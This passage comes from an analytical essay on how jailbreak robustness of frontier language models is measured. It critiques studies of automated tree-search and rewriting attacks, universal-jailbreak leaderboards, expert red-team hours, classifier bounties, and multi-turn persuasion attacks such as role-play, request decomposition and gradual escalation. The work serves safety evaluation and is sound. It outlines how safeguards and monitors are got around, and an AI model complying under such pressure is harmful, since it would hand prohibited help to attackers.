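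Kapoor and colleagues drop the less likely branches to keep the tree manageable, which can leave out much of the total probability. If they kept at least 90% of the probability at each of 20 steps, the tree could contain as little as 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the total. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which a developer always has but outside testers of a hosted model often don't.

### Adaptive attacks against static ones

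In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. They report breaking most of the defences more than 90% of the time, though most had originally come with reported attack success rates near zero. The original scores were probably accurate for the attacks used in those tests, but it was complacent to offer them as evidence about attackers who would study the defence. These were mostly research defences, so the result doesn't give a success rate for attacks on a large developer's layered safeguards.

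*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, provides better evidence on automated attackers. It first appeared in June 2026 with results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and Franco later added Fable 5.1. He used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from insults and bad medical advice to malware and child exploitation. An open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks. Whenever a first judge flagged a reply, five models from different companies reviewed it, and Franco counted a jailbreak if at least four agreed.

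| Type of attack | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over a tree of prompts | Yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting (incomplete runs) | Yes | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasive rewording | No | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

For Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, a tester who used only the fixed disguises would have reported rates 50 to 125 times lower than tree search achieved. Some of that difference comes from how attempts are counted. An attempt with a fixed disguise is one prompt, while an attempt at repeated rewriting could include up to 96 (12 rounds in each of eight parallel streams). These figures don't show how much of the adaptive attacks' advantage would remain if the fixed disguises also had dozens of tries per goal. A fair comparison would give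 both kinds of attack the same number of queries, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording, written without feedback, worked nearly as often as a full tree search. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which could account for part of the increase, and he is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size.

About half of the successes in the tree search came at the first step. Franco concludes that more computing brings the attacker diminishing returns. Diminishing returns are expected when goals vary widely in difficulty, because the attacker achieves the easy ones early and only the hard ones remain. But the search was only three levels deep, so the data can't show whether the model would still resist the hard goals at the thirtieth step.

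Franco also argues that much of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search comes from declining to answer. Fable 5 returned some text in 56% of attempts (under tree search and persuasion together) and Opus 4.8 in 91%. Among tree-search attempts that drew a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. These rates are useful to an engineer who wants to know which layer is stopping attacks, but they are a poor reason to call the two systems equally robust, because an attacker who gets an empty reply has failed. The two models also answered different prompts, so the rates compare different sets of attacks.

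The choice of panel rule matters more here than sampling error. For tree search and persuasion combined, Fable 5's rate is 4.5% if one judge's vote is enough, 2.7% under the four-vote rule and 0.8% if all five judges must agree. Opus 4.8 is more robust than Fable 5.1 when the rule requires at least three votes, but less robust when one or two are enough. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, so its first place is the safest part of the ranking to quote.

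### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI tested whether a program could produce a *reusable* attack by recombining public techniques. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the July announcement, describes 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and the others disguise it, add pressure or follow up on the first answer. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced tester compose another 500, with both sets spread evenly over the 23 core strategies.

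All 1,500 attacks are static. Some include a follow-up message, but its text doesn't depend on the model's reply. There are 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests that experts reviewed, and half are plainer requests with obvious harmful intent.

Testing every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

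1. Each attack faced eight goals and advanced if it worked on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals and advanced if they worked on at least half.
3. The remaining attacks faced all 72 goals and counted as universal jailbreaks if they worked on at least 75%, or 54.

This screen rejects few good attacks. An attack that the judge would pass on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of clearing the first stage and is almost certain to clear the next.

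The judge is a greater source of doubt. It combines three automated scores, for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content the reply contains, and a reply must reach the threshold on all three. Nobody checked whether the instructions would work. Team members labelled 600 replies by hand, and the judge matched their labels 89% of the time after they reviewed the disagreements. They didn't recheck the cases where the judge and labeller already agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement figure.

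In that sample, every reply that was finally counted as a real jailbreak came from Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.3. None of the 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 counted. The labellers had at first marked five GPT-5.5 replies as jailbreaks that the judge had missed, but the second review reversed all five. The judge's overall miss rate of 23.6% therefore comes entirely from the Gemini and Grok replies. Nobody has measured how often the judge misses successful attacks on Claude or GPT models, and the results for those models depend on that rate.

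Because the judge misses some jailbreaks, the 75% threshold is also stricter than it looks. In biology the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks. If that rate holds for every attack, an attack that worked on every biological goal would score about 67% on average and usually fail the test. In cyber, where the judge missed 11%, an attack would need a true success rate of about 85% to score 75%. These rates are rough, since the biology figure rests on 60 replies and its interval runs from 23% to 46%. Attacks can still pass in biology, as expert-composed attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did ten times. But FAR.AI's cost table shows no universal jailbreak in biology for any of its four main models, including the two that were easily jailbroken elsewhere, and the judge may be part of the reason. Timm and colleagues say that missed jailbreaks don't change their overall conclusions, which is fair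 for the ranking of the four models but less convincing for the biology column.

Neither random nor expert-composed attacks produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The headline costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are the money the team spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found that way (63 and 18, respectively). The cost of more than $14,200 for Fable 5 and Sol comes from a model of an attacker's spending.

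That model, in Appendix B of the report, describes someone who takes candidate attacks in random order, screens each on eight goals, tests the survivors on 103 and stops at the first universal jailbreak. The 103 is the sample needed to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an attack at 75% and an 80% chance of recognising one at 85%. Roughly,

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried.

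When the team found no universal jailbreak, it used the zero-failure bound to estimate how many candidates an attacker would need to try. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.3% of attacks in the pool are, so an attacker drawing from the same pool should expect to try at least 333 to find one. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives a lower bound on the attacker's expected cost in dollars.

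| Measure | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | none found |
| Modelled cost with screening, median domain | $164 | $393 | above $14,200 |
| Modelled cost without screening, median domain | $925 | $3,300 | above $14,200 |

The advertised gap of "more than a hundredfold" comes from dividing $14,200 by $58, which mixes the two methods. Using the modelled cost for all three models, the gap between Grok and the two strongest is at least 87-fold in the median domain and at least 69-fold in cyber. The ranking is the same either way, but the size of the gap depends on the method. The $14,200 figure is also the same for both strong models, so we can't tell from it which is harder to break.

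Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" $14,200 to find it. This overstates the result, because the bound is on the *average* cost of a random search, and a lucky attacker can spend less. If 0.3% of candidates work, someone who spends a tenth of the average cost, about $1,400, has nearly a 10% chance of finding one. If just under 0.3% of the 100 million combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be roughly 300,000 of them, many of them near-copies of each other.

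The zero-failure bound also treats the 1,000 attacks as independent, although they are built on 23 core strategies. If all the attacks built on one strategy succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 23 observations, and the upper bound on the universal share would rise from 0.3% to about 12%. The correct bound is probably well below 12%, because the added disguises do change the outcome, but this uncertainty makes $14,200 look too precise.

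The bound doesn't cover adaptive attackers. It applies only when every candidate is drawn from the same pool in the same way, whatever happened to the earlier ones. An attacker who learns from refusals changes which candidates come next, and may write some that aren't in the pool. The team left out adaptive methods because repeating the search against a live model for every attack and goal would have cost too much. It acknowledges that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress.

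Before publication, Timm and colleagues sent the companies an unredacted version for factual corrections and security fixes. The report includes no replies from them, so readers can't tell from it whether Google or Grok's developer disputes the severity of the findings or has since fixed the weaknesses.

For Fable 5, the test supports a sentence like this:

"In July 2026, we tested 1,000 randomly assembled static attacks on requests in five domains. None got replies that our judge counted as harmful on 75% or more of the requests in any domain. If the attacks are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on the share of such attacks that would reach that threshold is 0.3%. We have not measured how often our judge misses harmful replies from this model, and we did not test attackers who learn from the model's replies."

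### Two verdicts on the same models

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. Franco collected 620 harmful replies from Fable 5 and 1,315 from Opus 4.8, and concluded that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Most of this disagreement comes from their different success criteria. Franco counts every request that some attack unlocks, and his adaptive programs write a new attack for each request. FAR.AI counts an attack only if it unlocks three quarters of a domain, so a model could comply with every request under a different attack and still have no universal jailbreak.

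Opus 4.8 is an example of how both results can hold. In Franco's cybersecurity category, repeated rewriting succeeded against it on 18.5% of requests. That is a serious weakness, but it is far below 75%, even with an attack written for each request.

The choice of topics explains more of the difference for Fable 5. In cybersecurity, the one domain that both studies clearly cover, Fable 5 complied with 0.6% of requests under tree search and none under one-shot persuasion. Most of its failures were on topics that FAR.AI didn't test, such as misinformation and hate speech. The two studies' results also agree where their methods were similar, since Franco's static disguises almost never worked on either model.

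This explanation is well supported, but it remains an inference because nobody has rescored one study's data by the other's rule. FAR.AI could check it by publishing the share of goals that at least one of its 1,500 attacks unlocked. Because of the screen, FAR.AI tried most attacks on only eight goals per domain, so the figure would cover few goals, but it would be much closer to Franco's measure.

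"Reliably breakable" is too strong a description of Fable 5. An attacker who needed one particular request to work, such as a criminal with a specific plan, had about a 5% chance of success with Franco's tree search. But a journalist or researcher who only wanted to show that the model can fail could try hundreds of requests, and at least one would almost certainly work.

### Formal guarantees

All the tests so far leave search uncertainty because they only sample the possible attacks. A formal guarantee would remove it for a defined set of inputs by proving mathematically that none of them makes the system break a stated rule. The proof would also cover attacks in the set that nobody has thought of.

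No developer appears to have published a guarantee of this kind against jailbreaks for a deployed frontier system. The models are too large, and the possible conversations too numerous, to check every case. A proof also needs an exact definition of a harmful reply, but harmfulness is currently judged by human reviewers or by models that make mistakes. A proof that a judge will never flag a reply would not rule out harmful replies that the judge misses.

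The exact calculation by Kapoor and colleagues shows the technique's current limits, since it gives a probability for only one prompt at a time, over a truncated tree of replies from a small model, and relies on a judge to label the branches. Guarantees for narrower rules are more practical. Engineers can often prove, for example, that an agent without permission to send email can't send any, whatever hidden instructions it receives. Such a proof covers the software around the model and limits what a successful attack can achieve, but the attack may still change what the model writes.

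## Expert red teams, bounties and outside testers

Automated attackers mostly reword or recombine ideas that people have already had. Skilled people can also study one system's safeguards and invent an attack on it. In expert red teaming, experienced testers try an idea, work out which safeguard stopped it, and adjust. Developers use their own staff, hire security firms, invite government institutes, or run bounties that pay outsiders for successful attacks. The developer usually supplies harmful requests and rules for grading the replies, and the testers look for a universal jailbreak.

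A success rate is a poor summary of this kind of testing. A tester may discard hundreds of draft attacks before finding one that makes the model comply with nearly every request, and after that the failed drafts hardly matter. Testers therefore often report how long the first success took. Davies, whose team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses this measure, calls it "a pretty rough metric". Testing often ends without a success because the money runs out or the release date arrives, and the time spent is then only a lower bound on the time needed. A model that withstood 40 hours of attack might have failed in the 41st hour, or it might never have failed.

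### The constant-rate bound

The simplest model assumes that a team has the same chance of success in every hour, whatever it has already tried. If the rate is λ per hour, the chance of no success in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

λ ≤ 3/T.

The rule of three also works with hours in place of prompts. If a team spends 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the rate of finding one could still be 0.003 per hour. An equally able team with h hours succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−λh), where λ is the hourly rate, so a team with 100 hours could have up to a 26% chance.

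| Hours available to the next team | Highest chance of success, given the 1,000-hour test |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 500 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

These are upper limits, and the true chance could be zero, but 1,000 hours of testing still provides limited reassurance. To bring the limit for a 100-hour team down to 5%, a developer would need about 5,800 hours of testing without a success, or 58 hours for every hour it expects an attacker to spend.

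A single success gives only a rough estimate of how long it takes to find a jailbreak. If a team finds a universal jailbreak after six hours, the best estimate of the average time is six hours, but the 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 237 hours.

When some searches succeed and others run out of time, the estimate of the mean time to success has to include the unfinished ones. Suppose five testers have 40 hours each. One succeeds after 10 hours, another after 25, and the other three fail. Averaging the two successes gives 17.5 hours, which ignores the 120 hours of unsuccessful searching. Counting the failures as successes at 40 hours gives 31 hours, which is still too short. Under the constant-rate model, the estimate is the total time divided by the number of successes, or 155/2 = 77.5 hours. Reporting either of the shorter figures would be an alarmist error. With only two successes, the 95%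 interval is again wide, from about 21 to 640 hours.

### Skill, shared methods and patches

The model treats all hours as equal, but some testers are more skilled than others. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 hours came from people skilled enough to have a realistic chance of success. The upper bound on their success rate is then 0.03 per hour instead of 0.003, and another equally skilled tester who spent 100 hours could have up to a 95% chance of success.

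Adding up many people's hours also hides how long each person worked. If an attack takes 150 hours to develop, ten people working separately for 100 hours each won't find it, but one person working full-time for a month might.

Testers who share methods spend many of their hours on the same ideas, much as prompts built on one template repeat the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes private red teams that have worked with the company over many launches and carry their techniques from one model to the next. This helps them find variants of earlier attacks quickly, but it makes their failure to break a model weaker evidence that an outsider who thinks differently would also fail.

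Patching between rounds causes the largest errors. Suppose a developer runs five rounds of 200 hours each. The testers find a universal jailbreak in each of the first four rounds, the developer fixes it each time, and the testers find nothing in the fifth. Only the last 200 of the 1,000 hours apply to the released version, so the bound is 0.015 per hour, and a team with 100 hours could have up to a 78% chance of finding one. If the testers had also succeeded in the fifth round, and the developer had released its fix without a sixth, nobody would have tested the released version and there would be no bound to report.

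### The 2025 classifier bounty

Anthropic's bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers is the best-known search that ended without a success. Anthropic trains these filters from a written list of what to allow and what to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that participants had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none had found a universal jailbreak. If every hour was equally likely to produce one, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.001 per hour.

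The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use, so Anthropic built a more permissive version and opened it to the public in February 2025. One participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week and an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts. This is consistent with the first result. At a rate of 0.001 successes per hour, 3,700 hours would produce 3.7 successes on average, so one success would have been unsurprising even if the two versions had been equally strong.

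Bounty hours are harder to interpret than a hired team's hours because participants decide whether to take part and how hard to try. Someone who has a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep it than submit it. A bounty that nobody wins is therefore better evidence that a model is robust when the reward is large and the organisers can show that skilled people took part.

Specialists later found more weaknesses. Davies said in December 2025 that AISI had worked with Anthropic on the classifiers and found, reported and helped to fix a number of attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks "against the best defended systems". Earlier figures for testing hours probably come from testers who didn't have such a tool, and a team that has it may need much less expert time.

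### AISI's trend figures

AISI has published the most widely quoted figures on expert effort. Davies gave times of about 10 minutes and just over seven hours for two models released six months apart. These match the roughly 40-fold rise in expert time in AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later in December 2025.

Both tests concerned biological misuse and used AISI's own experts, and the two attacks performed about equally well once found. But the testers already knew a public attack that broke the first model, which makes the rise look larger than it was. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. That experience would have had the opposite effect, shortening the second search and hiding some of the improvement. Nobody can tell from the published figures which effect was larger.

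Part of the 40-fold rise could also be a difference between companies. AISI describes the models only as "two leading AI systems", so they could have come from different companies. Davies found that the latest models from different companies took anywhere from about 30 minutes to about five hours, a tenfold spread at a single point in time.

Chance could also explain much of the difference. If each figure is a single discovery time, the constant-rate model gives a 95% interval for the true ratio from just above 1 to about 1,600. Two equally robust models would produce times that differ by a factor of 39 or more in one comparison out of 20. The interval is probably too wide, because every search takes some minimum amount of work, so real times are likely to vary less than the model assumes. A real improvement is still the best explanation, because Davies can identify its causes, including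 separate classifiers and additional training, but the factor of 40 is much less certain than the direction of the change.

AISI's other comparison comes from one model, which took about five hours to unlock for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so differences between companies can't explain the gap. The developer had concentrated its effort on biological misuse, so the comparison doesn't show that biological requests are naturally harder to unlock.

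The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that the time to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations". This wording is too reassuring because it makes a comparison of two systems in one domain sound like a property of newer models in general. The announcement adds that every system tested remains vulnerable. AISI's own post is more careful and limits the rise to certain models and categories of request. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because measuring compliance doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or usable by a novice.

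There is also no good reason to assume the trend will continue with the next model. In a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI attributes most of the differences in robustness to how much effort and money companies put into their defences. A company that spends less on defences for its next model could easily release one that takes minutes to break.

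### GPT-5.5

AISI tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in 2026. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented the institute from verifying that the final set-up worked.

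The evidence supports saying that experts broke a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in six hours and that no outside tester confirmed the repair. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness, so it goes too far to say "GPT-5.5 can be jailbroken in six hours", but it also goes too far to say that OpenAI fixed it.

Other outside teams also tested GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks they found. In biology, persistent experts got the model itself to fail, but a filter caught the high-priority jailbreaks. Both results concern attacks that OpenAI already knew about when it finished the safeguards. They are good evidence that the repairs worked on those attacks, but they don't show how long it would take to find a new jailbreak.

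### GPT-5.6

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026, using automated search, private red teams and AISI. The automated search for universal jailbreaks took more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips or the equivalent, or about 80 years on a single chip.

OpenAI measured the best attack from this search by how many tasks an attacker could complete with it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. This is a stricter test than checking whether the model gives one harmful reply. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the attacker succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in the first campaign and on none after OpenAI added further safeguards.

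The 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI had studied and defended against. Getting a comparable figure for the repaired system would require another search, in which the attack programs could adapt to the new safeguards. OpenAI says it will keep running automated red teaming after release, so it may eventually have such a figure.

Four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They saw much more than an ordinary user would, including the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and live labels from the classifiers. A tester with this information can find in hours what might take an outsider weeks, so the testers' times would underestimate how long an outsider would need. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. It doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks they found or how many hours they worked, so readers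 can't calculate the number found per hour.

AISI had similar access, along with the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and tested over several rounds while OpenAI improved the system. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to the system card's publication. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. AISI often needed only hours to find one, and the attacks appeared to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI says it has "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks, but this does not mean that all the repairs succeeded. AISI expects further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks.

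OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds there were, so it's unclear how much the unbroken record proves. If each round had the same chance of success, three successes in three rounds would put the 95% lower bound on that chance at only 37%, while ten in ten would put it at 74%. Rounds by one team aren't independent, because the testers learn about the system as they go, but this learning is a reason to expect the same testers to succeed again.

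The monitoring system's results are consistent with AISI's experience. On OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set, the system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6% of high-risk cyber conversations. The examples aren't typical of real use, so these figures don't estimate how much misuse gets through, but they do suggest that a persistent attacker has more gaps to look for in cybersecurity than in biology.

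OpenAI is less concerned about narrow jailbreaks. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and OpenAI argues that if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort rises exponentially. That is true if a single refusal ends the project. With a 90% chance of success at each step, an attacker would complete 50 steps without a refusal only 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can retry failed steps needs about 56 attempts for the 50 steps, and the effort rises only in proportion to the length of the task. OpenAI's account bans and monitoring across conversations make retries risky, so the effort probably grows at a rate between these two cases. AISI's universal jailbreaks avoided the need for a separate jailbreak at each exchange.

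A fair summary of the outside testing of GPT-5.6 would be:

"Before release, we mitigated all the jailbreaks that four private teams reported and worked to fix those that AISI reported. AISI, which had more information than the public has, found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expects to find more. We have no estimate of how long an attacker without that information would need."

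### Retesting after a fix

A developer can retest a repair by replaying the old attack or by asking people to get around the repair. Replaying the attack takes little effort and can catch old weaknesses that return in new models, but only having people look for new attacks produces evidence about how well the repair would withstand an attacker's next attempt.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes replaying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds with the company's latest automated attackers. It concludes that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" but doesn't report how many hours it takes to find a jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. The share of requests that the model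 doesn't refuse has therefore fallen from 41% to 8.5%, or by a factor of almost five. This is strong evidence of progress on the attacks in that set, but it doesn't show that an expert would need five times as long to find a new one.

OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, show why people should take part in a new search for attacks. An appendix to the Astra system card reports that a dot received 166 malicious emails and 334 harmless ones in each of 100 automated runs. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. If the emails are treated as independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.02% per email. Treating each run as one observation is more cautious and gives an upper bound of 3% per run. In another test, an attack program refined its emails in response to the agent's behaviour and failed in all 2,638 attempts.

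Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots disclose sensitive information and ask users for confirmation. They may have worked with an earlier version of the confirmation rules, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI changed the rules and retested "selected scenarios", where the changes fixed the problems. It judged the remaining risk acceptable because the attacks were often hard to reproduce and usually needed a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques. That may well be reasonable. But retesting only selected scenarios can easily miss others where the fix fails, so a developer should list the scenarios it didn't retest.

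### What to publish with an hours figure

- *Tester skill.* Readers need to know how many people took part, what they had broken before and how the hours were divided among them. The longest effort by one person belongs beside the total.
- *Access.* The developer should list anything the testers could see or do that the public can't. If their accounts were exempt from bans, for example, they could make mistakes that would have stopped a real attacker.
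- *Tools.* Automated attack programs, and any collection of jailbreaks that the team brought with it, can replace weeks of work. Computing time needs its own figure because there is no exchange rate between GPU-hours and expert hours.
- *Stopping rule.* A team that planned to stop at 200 hours provides different evidence from one that stopped when its members ran out of ideas. The developer should also say whether "six hours" means one person for six hours or six people for one.
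- *Every round.* The list should include the rounds in which testers succeeded, with the time each success took and what the developer changed afterwards.
- *The final version.* The developer should give the hours that testers spent searching the exact configuration it released, separately from any replay of old attacks. If nobody searched that configuration, the figure is zero hours.

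## Persuasion and pressure over many turns

A model that refuses a request at first may comply later in the same conversation, even if the user has no clever attack and only argues, claims to have authorisation or returns to the request from another angle. Reports often describe this as "giving in under pressure", a phrase that covers three outcomes with different causes and remedies.

### Prohibited help, abandoned answers and drift

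| Outcome | What counts as a failure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited help | Any reply gives help that the safeguards should prevent | The same requests made in a single message |
| Abandoned answer | The model drops a correct answer although the user has offered no new evidence | The same question asked again without any disagreement |
| Drift | The model breaks an instruction that it followed earlier in the conversation | A neutral conversation of the same length |

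A good result on one of these is poor evidence about the others. A filter for dangerous content would not catch a medical chatbot that changes a correct dose because the user insists. A model that never changes its answers would keep the wrong ones along with all the correct ones.

The outcomes also differ in whether the model can recover. Once an attacker has the instructions for a weapon, a refusal at the next turn doesn't help, so the tester should record the first failure. A model that abandons a correct answer or breaks an instruction may correct itself two turns later, so for those outcomes the share of conversations in a failed state at each turn is more useful.

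### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The most widely reported figures on prohibited help come from the networking and security company Cisco. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and together the models faced 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies.

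Conley and Chang use the textbook margin-of-error formula, which treats every attack as independent. Their largest margin for single prompts is 2.11 percentage points. The multi-turn attacks are clustered, like prompts that share a template, averaging about 4.8 per conversation. The last two columns of the table apply the same formula, first to about 466 attacks per model and then to about 97 conversations per model. Both columns assume that the attacks were spread evenly across the models.

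| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Margin if attacks are independent | Margin if each conversation counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | ±2.9 | ±6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | ±3.9 | ±8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | ±4.0 | ±8.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | ±4.5 | ±9.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | ±2.9 | ±6.4 |
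| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | ±2.4 | ±5.4 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | ±4.1 | ±9.0 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | ±4.2 | ±9.2 |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 under multi-turn attack is 13.5 points, which exceeds the margin of error of about 10.6 even under the more cautious calculation that counts each conversation once. That calculation doesn't support finer rankings, though. Eight of the 15 models scored between 7.89% and 16.20%, and even the difference between the best and worst of those eight could be chance.

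The 24.68% figure for GPT-5.4 is the share of attacks that succeeded, though readers will probably take it as the share of conversations in which the model gave way. If all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together, about 25% of conversations would contain a success. If attacks were independent, with 4.8 in each conversation, about 74% would. Cisco could settle what the actual share is by publishing the number of successful attacks in each conversation.

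### More than a difference in turns

Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's result as a ninefold increase, but the results for Amazon's three Nova models are a good reason to doubt that a longer conversation makes GPT-5.4 nine times easier to break. Attack success rates against the Nova models *fell* by between 26 and 35 points in the multi-turn test. Extra turns shouldn't make an attacker's job harder, since an attacker with five turns can open with the single prompt that would have worked. The two tests therefore probably used different goals or opening messages, or the multi-turn test didn't count a conversation as broken whenever any reply failed.

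Besides the number of turns, the two tests therefore probably differ in their requests, methods or way of counting. The single prompts rely on templates such as impersonation and paraphrase. The multi-turn attacks use five conversational strategies, including role-play, breaking a request into parts, and gradual escalation. By the standard Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing success rates, the ninefold difference between the two tests does not measure how much persistence adds.

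Repetition alone could account for part of the rise. If each prompt had GPT-5.4's 2.74% chance of success, at least one of five unrelated prompts would succeed 13% of the time. A test that isolated persuasion would give one group of attackers a five-turn conversation and another group five separate one-message conversations, with the same goals and judge.

Comparing Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning setting on and off avoids most of these problems. With the setting on, the model works through a problem before it answers. Cisco states that the model, testing software and prompt bank were the same in both cases. The multi-turn attack success rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning on, and even if each conversation counts only once, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 33 to 57 points. A robustness claim about "Grok 4.1 Fast" is therefore incomplete without the setting, though a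 result for one model from one company doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general.

Success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Across all the models, role-play succeeded most often (29.89%) and gradual escalation least often (20.04%), but within every strategy, the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains if customers conclude that models need extra protection. The report's subtitle describes frontier models' response to pressure as "collapse", which is alarmist given that eight of the 15 models resisted more than 83% of attacks and three did better than they had against single prompts. The body of the report is more careful. Conley and Chang explain that they tested models without the filters and instructions of a finished product, and that they partly chose prompts that tend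 to succeed. They took the success labels from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they give no error rates for the judging. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang also says that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for a product with guardrails.

Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL found a smaller effect of extra turns when they tested models that use tools to carry out tasks. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes their automated attacker, STING, which splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps and adapts each request to the replies. Across 176 harmful scenarios, multi-turn attacks consistently beat single prompts, and for some models they roughly doubled the rate at which the agent completed the harmful task.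 This increase is also measured against existing single-prompt tests, but together with Cisco's results for most of its models, it is fairly strong evidence that extra turns make attacks more successful.

### Anthropic's case against single-prompt tests

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which criticizes tests that stop after one message. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its central argument that, because people extract harmful information by gradual escalation, "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic's recommendations draw on the company's experience rather than a new experiment, so estimates of the size of the problem have to come from studies like those above.

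Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own. The user's intent to target vulnerable people is visible only in the whole conversation, so a judge that scores replies one at a time will miss it.

Anthropic recommends having another model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. A script written in advance can't adapt, so its next line may make no sense after an unexpected reply. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

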